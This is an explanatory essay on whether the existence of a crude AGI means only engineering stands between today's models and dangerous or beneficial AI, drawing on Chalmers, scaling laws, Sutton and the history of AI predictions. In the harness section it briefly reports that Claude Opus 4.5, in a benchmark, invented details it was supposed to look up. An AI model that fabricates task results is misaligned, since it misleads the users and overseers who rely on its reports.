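# Does a crude AGI mean that only engineering stands between us and dangerous or beneficial AI?

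## What the claim says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine's ability to do many unrelated kinds of intellectual work, as a person can, instead of a single job such as playing chess. Definitions differ over how well the machine has to perform. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, uses the term mainly for systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. A crude AGI falls well short of that, because it handles many unrelated kinds of task but does so unevenly, unreliably or below the level of a skilled human. People disagree about whether the chatbots and software agents of 2026 already qualify.

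People who think a crude AGI already exists sometimes conclude that only engineering stands between us and AI that could do enormous harm or enormous good. They reason that the hard part is over, because machine intelligence is evidently possible and a poor version of the general kind is already running. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a closely related claim in a January 2025 blog post, which Al-Sibai quoted in *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Figured Out How to Build AGI*: "We are now confident we know how to build AGI." A day later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Sam Altman thinks that AGI is basically a solved problem* that the systems had faults he had been pointing out for years, some of them for decades, and that nobody had a principled solution to any of them.

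Written out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. Machine intelligence is possible.
2. A crude AGI exists.
3. Known methods can close whatever gap separates that system from more capable ones.
4. So dangerous or beneficial AI needs only engineering.

It is easy to leave out step 3, and then steps 1 and 2 seem to yield the conclusion by themselves. They don't.

Premise 1 has to mean that machines can match human intelligence or go well beyond it, because premise 2 already covers the weaker claim that some machine can be somewhat intelligent. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives two reasons to believe the stronger claim. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine made of law-governed parts, which other machines could in principle emulate. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, ought to be able to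 produce it too. Chalmers also thought, in 2010, that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. This is consistent with his argument, because such machines could be possible even if nobody yet knew how to build them.

Machine intelligence could be possible (premise 1) and a crude AGI could exist (premise 2) without engineering being all that remains. The method that produced the crude AGI might level off, with each doubling of computing power helping less than the one before, and never reach the level of a competent office worker. A mind far beyond any human's might be possible only through some other method that nobody has thought of. No amount of engineering on the existing system would then produce the better one. Premises 1 and 2 don't rule this out, so the argument also needs premise 3.

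Chalmers gives a real example that supports the same point, starting from human-level intelligence rather than a crude AGI. Biological reproduction produces human-level minds every day, but doing it more, or better, does not produce smarter ones. Brain emulation might have the same limit, because past a certain accuracy, a more faithful copy of a brain is no smarter than the brain. So even a full human-level system would not by itself give anyone a way to build a better one.

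Premise 3 is also where informed people disagree. Sarma and colleagues call it the "capability crux", arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting, and divide it into two questions: whether scaling (giving models more computing power and data) will keep producing gains at the rate it has, and whether those gains are the kind that general intelligence requires. Someone could answer yes to the first and no to the second. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), for example, accepts that the scaling curves are real but rejects the view that the gap is "quantitative, not qualitative", arguing that a bigger model is still a fixed structure that cannot reshape itself to suit the problem.

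### How strong the inference is meant to be

The claim "A crude AGI exists, so the rest is engineering" could mean that the existence of a crude AGI guarantees an engineering path to dangerous or beneficial AI. The imaginary world above and the case of reproduction refute that version.

The claim might only mean that a crude AGI makes an engineering path likely, since working prototypes tend to get better. This is an empirical claim, so no thought experiment can refute it. It needs support from a track record, and AI's record is mixed. Chalmers describes a long series of optimistic predictions by the pioneers of one method after another, each followed by a period of disappointment.

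The claim can also be read as a conditional guarantee that an engineering path exists if the builders used a method that people can improve. Chalmers calls this an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems, and uses it to argue that human-level AI would soon lead to AI beyond any human. The conditional is true more or less by definition, so the difficulty is in showing whether today's method is extendible, and how far. Chalmers also starts from a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, so somebody who starts from a crude AGI must also account for the progress needed to reach that level.

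### More capable, dangerous, beneficial

The argument has a second gap, because premise 3 is about more *capable* systems and the conclusion is about dangerous or beneficial ones.

Chalmers writes that people care about an explosion of intelligence because they care about particular capacities, including doing science, creating weapons, bringing about world peace and being happy. Whether a capacity rises with general ability is a separate question for each one. He finds this more plausible for science than for happiness.

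Reliable benefit looks like the hardest of the three destinations to reach by engineering. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio expects that humanity could well gain immensely from advanced AI, but only if people learn to control such systems and to coordinate the companies and countries racing to build them. Getting rival governments to agree is not engineering in the ordinary sense. Danger requires neither condition, since a system that does something other than what its owners want may be very dangerous, but nobody can count on it for good results.

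Even leaving danger aside, a capability can exist without its expected effects on the world. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The exact dates are unreliable, because changes of wording can shift such answers by ten or fifteen years, but that does not account for a gap of 69 years.

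The claim that known methods can close the gap needs separate tests for capability, danger and reliable benefit, and there's no reason to expect all three to give the same result.

### How developers make current models

Whether the known methods are enough depends on what they are. The systems in question are mostly large language models with a lot of software around them.

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers feed it enormous quantities of text split into words and fragments of words. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every piece that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the piece that did come next, and repeats this across trillions of pieces. Grammar,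 facts and ways of working through a problem all help to predict text, so the model learns a lot of each without anyone programming them in.

Pretraining produces a model that predicts text well but is a poor assistant. Developers next fine-tune the model on examples of instructions and suitable answers, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task. The attempts are scored by a test suite for a computer program, an answer key for a mathematics problem, or a second model trained to imitate human preferences. Training then adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that these later stages have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or even more.

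A model's parameters stay frozen after training. When the model is in use, it can use extra computing power for a long chain of intermediate reasoning, and it can draw on any text in its context window, the stretch of material it can take in at once. But this work doesn't change its parameters. The model lacks continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring lasting knowledge and skills after training, which researchers are working hard to develop.

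Most users interact with a model inside a harness, the software that passes the model's commands to its tools, manages its files and, as *SkillBuffBench* (2026) notes, determines what text enters the context window. The harness matters a great deal. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of such systems, reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% on software-repair tasks in one harness and 53.6% in another, with the same parameters. Changing the model matters at least as much. In a single harness, the score rose from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with the later Claude Opus 4.

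This makes "a crude AGI exists" slightly ambiguous, because what exists is a model paired with a software harness. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, combines nine models with five harnesses and counts the result as 45 systems. Adding software does not always improve performance. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 did worse inside Anthropic's own agent harness than without one. In one set of tasks it started helper agents without the tools they needed, used much of its context on their failures, and later invented some of the details it was supposed to look up.

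### Telling engineering from a new idea

Engineering progress is improvement by known methods, such as adding computing power or data, building better tools, and fixing faults. A conceptual advance is a new principle or explanation that existing methods do not supply. A third category, incremental invention, is the steady production of small new techniques within an existing approach. It makes up a lot of the work in AI, so an accurate account of progress has to include it.

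Where a piece of progress falls on this scale depends on whether the builders can write down in advance what to do more of, and whether they can forecast the result.

A larger training run is easy to specify, and its results are fairly predictable. It requires more parameters, more text, and computing power in proportion to the product of the two. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), researchers found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error in pretraining falls predictably as these inputs grow, over many orders of magnitude. These regularities, called scaling laws, let a laboratory study small models cheaply and estimate how a huge one will perform. The estimates can be wrong, and small experiments led two of the major scaling studies to conflicting results. The paper concludes that the laws hold even for models of a few million parameters if researchers tune them rigorously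 and extrapolate carefully. However, the laws forecast prediction error, and it is much less certain how that translates into skill at a task nobody has tried.

Finding a better training recipe falls between engineering and research. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) shows how close to engineering it can come. The researchers fitted a curve to the early part of a reinforcement-learning run, using three numbers: the ceiling on performance, how efficiently computing power turns into gains, and the midpoint of the climb. Curves from the early stages closely matched the final results of much longer runs. Their recipe only combined existing techniques. But they also found that different methods have different ceilings, and that a method that looks better in a small run can turn out worse in a large one. The forecast works once somebody has chosen a recipe, but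 nobody could have scheduled the search for one with a higher ceiling and known what it would find.

Even the forecast can fail without warning. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of two reinforcement-learning runs. One curve rises without limit and the other bends toward a plateau, but they were often nearly indistinguishable over those steps. When the researchers continued to step 350, using almost twice the computing power, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the unlimited curve, while the run on mathematics and code flattened out. This makes premise 3 hard to settle from a graph, because the same early data can fit a method that will keep improving or one that is about to stop.

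The first statement of a new learning principle meets neither condition for engineering. Back-propagation, for example, calculates how much each parameter contributed to an error and so how to correct it. Before anyone had the idea, nobody could have planned to do more of it, and anyone who could describe it precisely enough to order it would already have had the idea. The classification therefore depends on the date, because a conceptual advance becomes a known method once someone states it, and later users can treat it as engineering.

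Genewein and colleagues similarly separate "evolutions" of the current approach, such as continual learning and much longer context, from "paradigm shifts", such as completely new architectures. Scaling is the only one of their routes to superintelligence for which forecasters can fit a model to past data, and they consider true paradigm shifts close to impossible to predict.

Incremental invention is an odd case for the test, because no one can name next year's small techniques, yet their combined effect has followed a fairly steady trend. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year, investment about 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3 times, mostly through many small changes. Together these factors increase effective computing power roughly elevenfold a year, which they round down to ten, with a lot of uncertainty in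 each factor. Money and hardware account for a bit under fourfold of that. The remaining factor of about three comes from invention, which people who extrapolate the trend assume will continue at the same rate.

Premise 3 depends on what "known methods" means. If it means only scaling up what already exists, few serious people defend the premise, since even those whom Sarma and colleagues describe as confident in scaling expect architectural improvements along the way. The premise is much more plausible if the term also covers many small inventions that nobody has made yet, but then "only engineering" rather understates what remains to be done.

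The claim could be true even if the remaining engineering is expensive and slow. Sarma and colleagues put the big technology companies' investment in AI infrastructure at more than $300 billion a year as of early 2025, and think the most informative evidence on premise 3 will come from single training runs that cost $10 billion or more. The most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom spent about $500 million over a decade. Progress can also be slow after the main idea is known. Wolf Tivy (2023) recounts in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly* that the recent wave of deep learning came from running training ideas from the 1980s on graphics processors, after decades in which neural networks mostly stagnated.

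## The case that only engineering remains

Premise 3 is that known methods can close the gap between a crude AGI and more capable systems. Chalmers gives the most careful argument for a similar claim, which he calls the "extension premise": if human-level AI exists, AI more intelligent than any human will follow within decades. He excludes what he calls defeaters, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop, so the premise is about what people could do if nothing prevented it.

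He starts from an ordinary fact about computing, which is that new products quickly go out of date because better ones replace them. He expects the same to happen to human-level AI, and gives a three-step argument:

1. If there is human-level AI, its makers will have used an extendible method.
2. If they used an extendible method, people will soon be able to extend it.
3. Extending it will yield AI more intelligent than any human.

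Chalmers points out that steps 2 and 3 follow from his definition of an extendible method as one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. If the method turned out to be too hard to improve, it was never extendible and step 1 was false, so the whole argument depends on step 1.

In step 3, "extendible" has to mean a little more than it first appears to. Chalmers counts a machine as human-level if it is as intelligent as an average person, but his conclusion is about a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent person. A method could take a machine from average to somewhat above average and then stall well short of the best scientists, so the argument needs a method that extends at least past the most intelligent person.

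### Which methods extend

Chalmers thinks three methods of building a human-level AI could probably be extended to build a more intelligent one, though biological reproduction and brain emulation don't obviously extend this way. Almost every program could be better, so if programmers wrote a human-level AI by hand, they could probably improve it. If the AI came from machine learning, they could improve the learning algorithm and extend the learning process. The same goes for artificial evolution, in which programs vary and compete over many generations.

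Today's models come from machine learning, so they fall on the favourable side of Chalmers's list. Extending a learning process by running it for longer on more data is engineering, but improving the learning algorithm might take a small trick or a new principle. His argument holds if either kind of work succeeds, whereas premise 3 is true only if the engineering, perhaps with many small tricks, is enough.

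He also has a fallback in case the first human-level AI comes from a method that can't be extended. If it is an emulated brain, for example, its makers could run many copies on fast hardware, alter them, or study them to learn how thinking works, and any of these might lead to a method that can be extended. This makes step 1 harder to deny, but it doesn't support the claim that only engineering remains, because studying a brain to learn how it thinks is a search for a new idea.

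The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that nobody could design a mind better than a human one without completely understanding human psychology. Chalmers replied that machine learning and artificial evolution may reach intelligence by a route quite unlike the human one, so their users don't need that understanding. His reply is important support for the engineering case, because the training procedure described earlier adjusts a model's parameters without anybody knowing in advance what the finished model will have to compute.

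### Limits on extension

Chalmers describes two ways to resist step 1. People might already be at a limit, either because no system could be more intelligent or because they are at a local maximum, like walkers on a hilltop who would have to go down before they could climb a higher hill. Or more intelligent systems might be possible, but the human ability to create intelligence might stop exactly at the human level. He finds neither very plausible. He later added that the space of possible computations is vast, and that it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to its limits.

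That reply works well against a limit on all possible minds, but less well against a limit on one method. It would be a strange coincidence if the limit on all minds sat exactly where humans are. But pretraining teaches a model to predict text that people wrote, so it would be no coincidence if its gains slowed near the level of those people. This worry applies less to reinforcement learning, since a test suite can reward a program that is better than any human would have written.

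Drew McDermott, another AI researcher, objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that his extension premise doesn't require this, because "small finite extendibility is enough". The premise is still true if a method can take a machine from human level to slightly beyond the best humans and no further.

In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon describe a more formal version of McDermott's objection. It relies on P ≠ NP, the unproven but widely believed conjecture that for some problems a computer can check an answer quickly but can't find one quickly. McDermott argued that if the conjecture is true, there is no extendible method. But his definition of an extendible method required each improved program to quickly solve every problem, up to some growing size, in one of these hard classes. Muehlhauser and Salamon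 agree that the conjecture is probably true, but reply that a machine could vastly outperform humans without meeting that requirement.

Chalmers also conceded that he doubts a single extendible method will lead from human-level AI to superintelligence. He expects machines to invent better methods as they get smarter, which depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that smarter designers produce correspondingly smarter designs. This concession matters more for premise 3 than for his own argument, because even on this optimistic account, today's method isn't enough to reach superintelligence, and machines would still have to invent new ones.

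A parody from a teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences shows how easily talk of extension can mislead. The teacher defined a superteacher as someone we teach to be better at teaching than any existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is part of the job, a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and an explosion of teaching would follow. Chalmers replies that we can certainly train ordinary teachers, but it isn't obvious that any simple extension of that training would yield a superteacher. Teacher training has long produced competent teachers, but that gives us little evidence about whether more of it would produce one far better than all the others.

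### Starting lower down

Someone who argues from a crude AGI must also assume that the method that produced it extends at least to human level. Chalmers's argument can't support this assumption, because he starts by assuming that some method has already reached human level.

McDermott's objection also regains its force at this lower starting point. Chalmers needs only a small finite extension because he assumes that the distance from an average person to the best one is not very great. Nobody knows how far a crude AGI is from human level in the tasks where it is weakest. If that distance is large, a method that can be extended only a little will not reach human level.

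The fallback of using the AI to search for a better method is also weaker if the AI is crude. A human-level AI would be a valuable assistant in that search, since it could do whatever an average researcher's assistant can do. A crude AGI might help, or it might be unreliable at the tasks the search requires. Chalmers noted that progress toward more capable AI could in principle begin with a system far below human level, provided it could improve itself or design better systems, but he thought it was not obvious that any such system exists.

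So a defender of premise 3 needs evidence about the methods AI researchers actually use and how far people have managed to extend them.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument from AI's history is by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that over 70 years of research, general methods that make use of more computing power have far outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject.

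Computer chess is his first example. Most researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves. Critics complained that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people play. Researchers working on Go also spent enormous effort trying to avoid search by using human knowledge. About twenty years after the chess result, search combined with learning from self-play made that effort irrelevant.

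In the 1970s, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, and they lost to entrants that used statistical methods and much more computation. Computer vision researchers used to program systems to look for edges and simple solid shapes. Modern neural networks use very little of this hand-programming and perform much better.

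Sutton attributes the pattern to how researchers plan. During a single project, the available computing power is roughly constant, so adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to get a better result. Over a slightly longer period, vastly more computing power becomes available, but the built-in knowledge makes the method more complicated and less able to use it.

If Sutton is right, critics who conclude that each thing current models can't do calls for its own new idea may be repeating the mistake of chess researchers, who thought a good program would need a theory of how grandmasters see the board. He says researchers should stop looking for simple ways to build in an understanding of space, objects or other agents, and build only the methods that can discover such things.

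But nobody can tell from the lesson which method will keep scaling. In Sutton's summary, a favoured approach improves for a while and then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from "an opposing approach based on scaling computation by search and learning". Somebody had to find that opposing approach each time. A speech researcher in the 1970s who accepted the lesson would have abandoned the vocal-tract models but would still have had to find the statistical ones. Sutton's examples are also cases where a scalable method turned out to exist. Most are tasks with a clear score, such as winning a game or transcribing a sentence, which gives extra search or learning a definite target.

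It isn't even clear whether language models follow the bitter lesson. They apply general learning to huge amounts of data, which Sutton recommends. But they also take in an enormous amount of human knowledge from that data, and he wrote that agents should be able to discover as people can, rather than contain what people have already discovered. When the podcaster Patel interviewed him in September 2025, they first discussed whether language models are a dead end. A person can therefore believe the bitter lesson and still doubt premise 3.

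### A recipe with a forecast

Scaling laws are the clearest example of a known recipe in AI. The most famous is a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a curve to the results. They also used their findings to train a 70-billion-parameter model named Chinchilla, and the formula is now known by that name. It is dated, and the laboratories do not publish the equivalent for their latest models, but it shows how the calculation works.

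The formula predicts a model's loss, the standard measure of its prediction error. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens (the words and fragments of words in the training text), the formula is:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. Both shrink as the model and the data grow, but slowly, because the exponents are small.

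Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training a model with ten times as many parameters on ten times as many tokens would take about 100 times as much computing power.

| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.163 | 0.086 |
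| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.81 |

So a hundredfold increase in computing power lowers the predicted loss from about 1.94 to about 1.81. The drop is small because most of the loss is a floor that nobody can remove, but it halves the part that the developer can remove, from about 0.25 to 0.12. Another hundredfold increase would halve that part again, taking off only about 0.06. If physical computing power for training grows a bit under fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues' estimates imply, each hundredfold increase takes about three and a half years.

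Besiroglu and colleagues later revised the constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), they reconstructed part of the data from the original paper's plots and found that the published formula fitted it poorly. Their version has a floor of about 1.82 and exponents of about 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. With these constants, the same hundredfold increase lowers the loss from about 1.97 to 1.89. The law keeps its general form, but the predicted gain is almost 30% smaller, which could matter to a developer deciding whether to pay for the larger run.

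The evidence for an engineering path is about as strong as such evidence can be. A developer who wants to lower a language model's loss needs more chips, more text and enough money, but not a new theory of language or thought.

### From lower loss to new abilities

A forecast of the loss doesn't show which abilities will appear, because the loss is an average over every token in a large body of text, and most of those tokens don't test an interesting ability. A model that gets slightly better at guessing commas and common words can lower its loss by as much as one that learns to find the mistake in a proof.

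Small improvements can also have large effects on long tasks. If a task has 20 steps that must all be right, and errors at different steps are independent, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the whole task about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes about 82% of the time. This ordinary improvement in each step would look like a new ability to somebody who saw only the completed tasks. Nobody could have predicted either change from the loss curve without knowing how the loss relates to the steps.

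In a blog post of 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to set thresholds for how capable AI may become before its developers have to prove that their safeguards are adequate. Perplexity is another way of writing the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is in effect choosing among. In the worked example with the original constants, it falls from about 6.9 to 6.1. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI calls it the closest approximation it has to a model's IQ. If that is right, scaling laws forecast something fairly close to general ability, which supports premise 3. But you can't tell from an IQ score which jobs a person can do, and OpenAI evidently doesn't think perplexity is enough by itself.

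The philosopher David Thorstad draws a much less encouraging lesson from how performance has grown with computing power. *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis* reports his argument that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, and predicting weather and oil reserves. He also points out that the number of transistors on a circuit grew about 33-millionfold in 50 years, but computers are obviously not 33 million times more intelligent.

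Thorstad argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion, and his argument is strong there. It is weaker against premise 3. Linear progress still reaches its goal if the funding lasts and progress doesn't level off, and chess programs went from weak to unbeatable through the kind of progress he describes. But his examples do show that the cost of each further step can rise very steeply, so an engineering path might exist but be too expensive for anyone to complete.

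### What copying and speed add

Software has some advantages over a human mind that don't depend on further gains in intelligence. Muehlhauser and Salamon list several. A program can run on more hardware than fits inside a skull, pass signals internally much faster than neurons do, carry out long chains of sequential steps quickly, and avoid some human errors of reasoning. Its owners can copy and edit it, and the copies can share a single goal. Sotala, in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, adds that digital minds could transfer skills to one another. Training a second human surgeon takes as many years as training the first, but a copy of a program that has learned a skill has that skill immediately.

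These advantages would matter a great deal even if intelligence stopped improving. Chalmers imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of brilliant people achieved in the five years of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. He thinks such a being would be many levels beyond us, though its advantage might lie entirely in speed and numbers. Adding speed and numbers mostly means buying and connecting computers, so this is a good argument that engineering could take us from human-level AI to something far more powerful.

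This argument is weaker for a crude AGI, because copies of a system share its faults. Whether running more copies can make up for those faults depends on the task. Suppose that a model solves a certain kind of problem in 1% of its attempts, that the attempts are independent, and that a computer can check the answers automatically. Then 500 attempts will produce at least one correct answer more than 99% of the time. If the model's chance of success is zero, no number of attempts will help. And if nobody can check the answers, nobody can pick out the correct ones from hundreds of wrong ones. In practice, attempts by copies of one model aren't independent, since the copies tend to make similar mistakes.

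Engineering therefore looks most promising in areas such as programming and formal mathematics, where a crude system sometimes succeeds and a computer can check whether it has. It looks much less promising for tasks such as running a company, where results take years to arrive and people disagree about them.

### What the heads of the laboratories say

The people who run the laboratories have the best view of unpublished results, and Altman has been the most direct of them. In June 2025, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us". He said the scientific insights that led to GPT-4 and o3, two of OpenAI's models, were hard-won but "will take us very far".

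This is slightly weaker than the claim that only engineering remains. "Very far" doesn't specify an endpoint, and in the same post he says that nobody knows how far beyond human-level intelligence we can go. He also expects existing tools to help researchers find further scientific insights and perhaps better algorithms. So he seems to think that more ideas are needed, but that they will be easier to find than the ones OpenAI already has. His plan for the future begins with solving the alignment problem, which he doesn't count as already done.

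Altman knows things that outsiders don't, but he also has to persuade investors to pay for very large amounts of computing power, so he would want them to believe "we know how to do this" whether or not it was true. Not all his rivals have agreed. When Time reported his January 2025 claim about knowing how to build AGI, it also quoted Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division. Asked whether AGI was achievable on existing hardware, Suleyman had said that the uncertainty was so high that categorical declarations felt "ungrounded".

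By July 2026, Altman was saying that humanity had entered the singularity, the period of runaway growth in machine intelligence. *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of an interview from that month, reports that he named transistors and electricity as the biggest physical bottlenecks to OpenAI's goal of "abundant intelligence", and admitted that the company had badly underestimated how much computing power it would need. This fits the engineering view well, but he was asked only about physical bottlenecks, and an abundant supply of today's intelligence would need many chips whether or not a better kind still required a new idea.

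Sam Altman's more recent statements point to a different obstacle, alignment. In an interview after OpenAI released its Astra model, he said, "We have not solved alignment", and that he believed no laboratory had. According to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*, he also said he gets nervous when he hears rumours of people who think they have solved it well enough to carry on training. On 30 November 2026, NDTV Profit reports, he wrote that the limits on progress in the immediate term would be alignment and monitorability (how well people can track what a model is doing). He called for limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become.

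He is no less confident about capability. At a conference held by Amazon's cloud business around the same time, he predicted that the next generation of models would be "like the smartest thing in the universe", according to TechRadar's *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (2026). The prediction came with an announcement of a larger partnership between the two companies, so it should carry less weight. His admission that alignment is unsolved is more credible, because it gives customers and regulators a reason to hold his company back.

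The laboratories have also acted consistently with what their leaders say. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work, at what it called a "real competitive cost". Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation requiring independent tests of advanced systems. A company that thought its method had stopped producing better models would have little reason to delay a training run to improve security. The delays suggest that both companies expect training with the current method to produce a considerably more capable model, and that neither is confident it could control the result.

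## The case that a first success does not predict the last step

In the 1950s and 1960s, AI researchers were confident that working prototypes had put them on the path to human-level machines. Several predicted when such machines would arrive, and those dates passed without them. Critics named the mistake the first-step fallacy, which means treating an early, limited success as evidence that the final goal lies on the same path. If the critics are right, a crude AGI gives us little reason to believe premise 3.

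The idea comes from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and linguist who worked on machine translation at MIT in the early 1950s and came to doubt that computers could ever do it well. According to Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023), he thought that getting a machine to do a new task badly is usually a far smaller step than improving it until it does the task well. In his experience, people who saw a computer do something new, even badly, repeatedly made the mistake of assuming that a little more development would make it flawless.

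The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made this argument against the whole field of AI in his RAND paper *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). Two AI researchers, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. He saw two possible explanations for AI's slowing progress. Researchers might be going the right way but finding each further gain harder, like people accelerating toward the speed of light. Or, as Dreyfus believed, they might be like the man in the tree, who has to come down and try something else.

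He was still making the argument in 2012, by then against people who were waiting for the singularity. He wrote that climbing a hill doesn't assure anyone of reaching the sky if they keep going. He also pointed out that calling something a first step assumes that there is a last one.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) lists the mistake first among four fallacies about AI. She describes it as the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. Her examples are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, each of which someone had hailed as a step toward something much bigger.

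The name therefore covers two gaps. Bar-Hillel worried about the gap between doing a task badly and doing it well. Mitchell worries, as Dreyfus mostly did, about the gap between doing one task and doing all of them. A crude AGI relates very differently to each gap.

### What the early researchers predicted

Dreyfus's clearest case is machine translation. In 1954 a team from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a translation system with 250 words and six rules of syntax, according to *Intelligence is not Artificial*, a history of the field. Bar-Hillel recalled that rapid progress in the first year of research convinced many of those involved that a working system was close. They had solved many problems, but those were the easy ones, and the "few" that remained were very hard.

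Five government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research over the next ten years. By 1963 Anthony Oettinger, who had built the first mechanical dictionary, thought the outlook was grim for anyone still hoping for fully automatic, high-quality translation. Computers could look up a word but couldn't use the context to choose between its possible translations. A bigger dictionary would add possible translations but no way to choose between them, so extending the methods behind the first success would not have produced this kind of translation.

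In 1959, Herbert Gelernter built a program that proved theorems from school geometry. He wrote in 1960 that hardly an expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they were not. Some observers had also overrated the first success. W. Ross Ashby, a leading figure in the field, praised the program for a new proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, which he said the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed. Dreyfus found that historians credited the proof to Pappus, who lived around AD 300.

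The most famous predictions came from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI. In 1957 he said that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1958 he, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw wrote that discovering such a theorem and composing music of real aesthetic value would require "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs. This is the same claim as premise 3. In October 1960 their chess program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner.

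Dreyfus (1972) reports in *What Computers Can't Do* that none of the 1957 predictions came true in their ten years. He also reports that Simon made a larger prediction in 1965, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

The pattern continued after Dreyfus's first paper. In the early 1980s, companies invested in expert systems, programs built from rules written by human specialists. Mitchell explains that these often failed in new situations because the specialists also relied on common sense they had never thought to write down. Funding dried up again by the end of the decade. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

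These cases are good evidence that AI researchers have often been overconfident, but weaker evidence that they were on the wrong path. Most of the predictions failed by missing a deadline, which can happen when the path is right but the engineering is slow.

### Papert's reply and the chess record

Seymour Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) is the most detailed reply to Dreyfus from inside the field. Papert worked on AI at MIT, where Dreyfus taught philosophy. His draft is very angry, and some of it defends Simon's honesty, but several of its points address Dreyfus's argument.

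The most serious objection to Dreyfus is that whenever one algorithm failed, he concluded that the problem had no solution. Simon and Newell openly reported technical difficulties with particular programs, and Dreyfus declared those difficulties absolute obstacles for all programs.

Papert also complained that Dreyfus ignored quantities. Dreyfus asked whether computers could play chess, when he should have asked how well they could play and on what machine. Even if the failures of the 1960s showed that the tasks were too hard for the computers of the time, a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might manage them. This early version of the argument for scaling has held up very well.

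He denied that AI had stagnated and said Dreyfus had no way to measure whether it had. In a young field, he argued, people build whole machines, as the first aviators built whole aeroplanes and flew them. In a mature field they work on specialised problems, and an outsider who judges them by finished machines sees no progress. His examples of mature aviation were supersonic airliners and atomic aircraft. Concorde first flew in 1969 and entered passenger service in 1976, but atomic aircraft never reached the last step. The United States had cancelled its nuclear aircraft programme in 1961, and no crewed aircraft has ever flown on nuclear power.

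Papert's best-known point is that a machine had "effortlessly defeated" Dreyfus at chess while his paper was in press. Dreyfus later replied that people had misread him. In 1965 he had written, correctly, that no chess program could yet play even amateur chess, but he had not said that none ever would.

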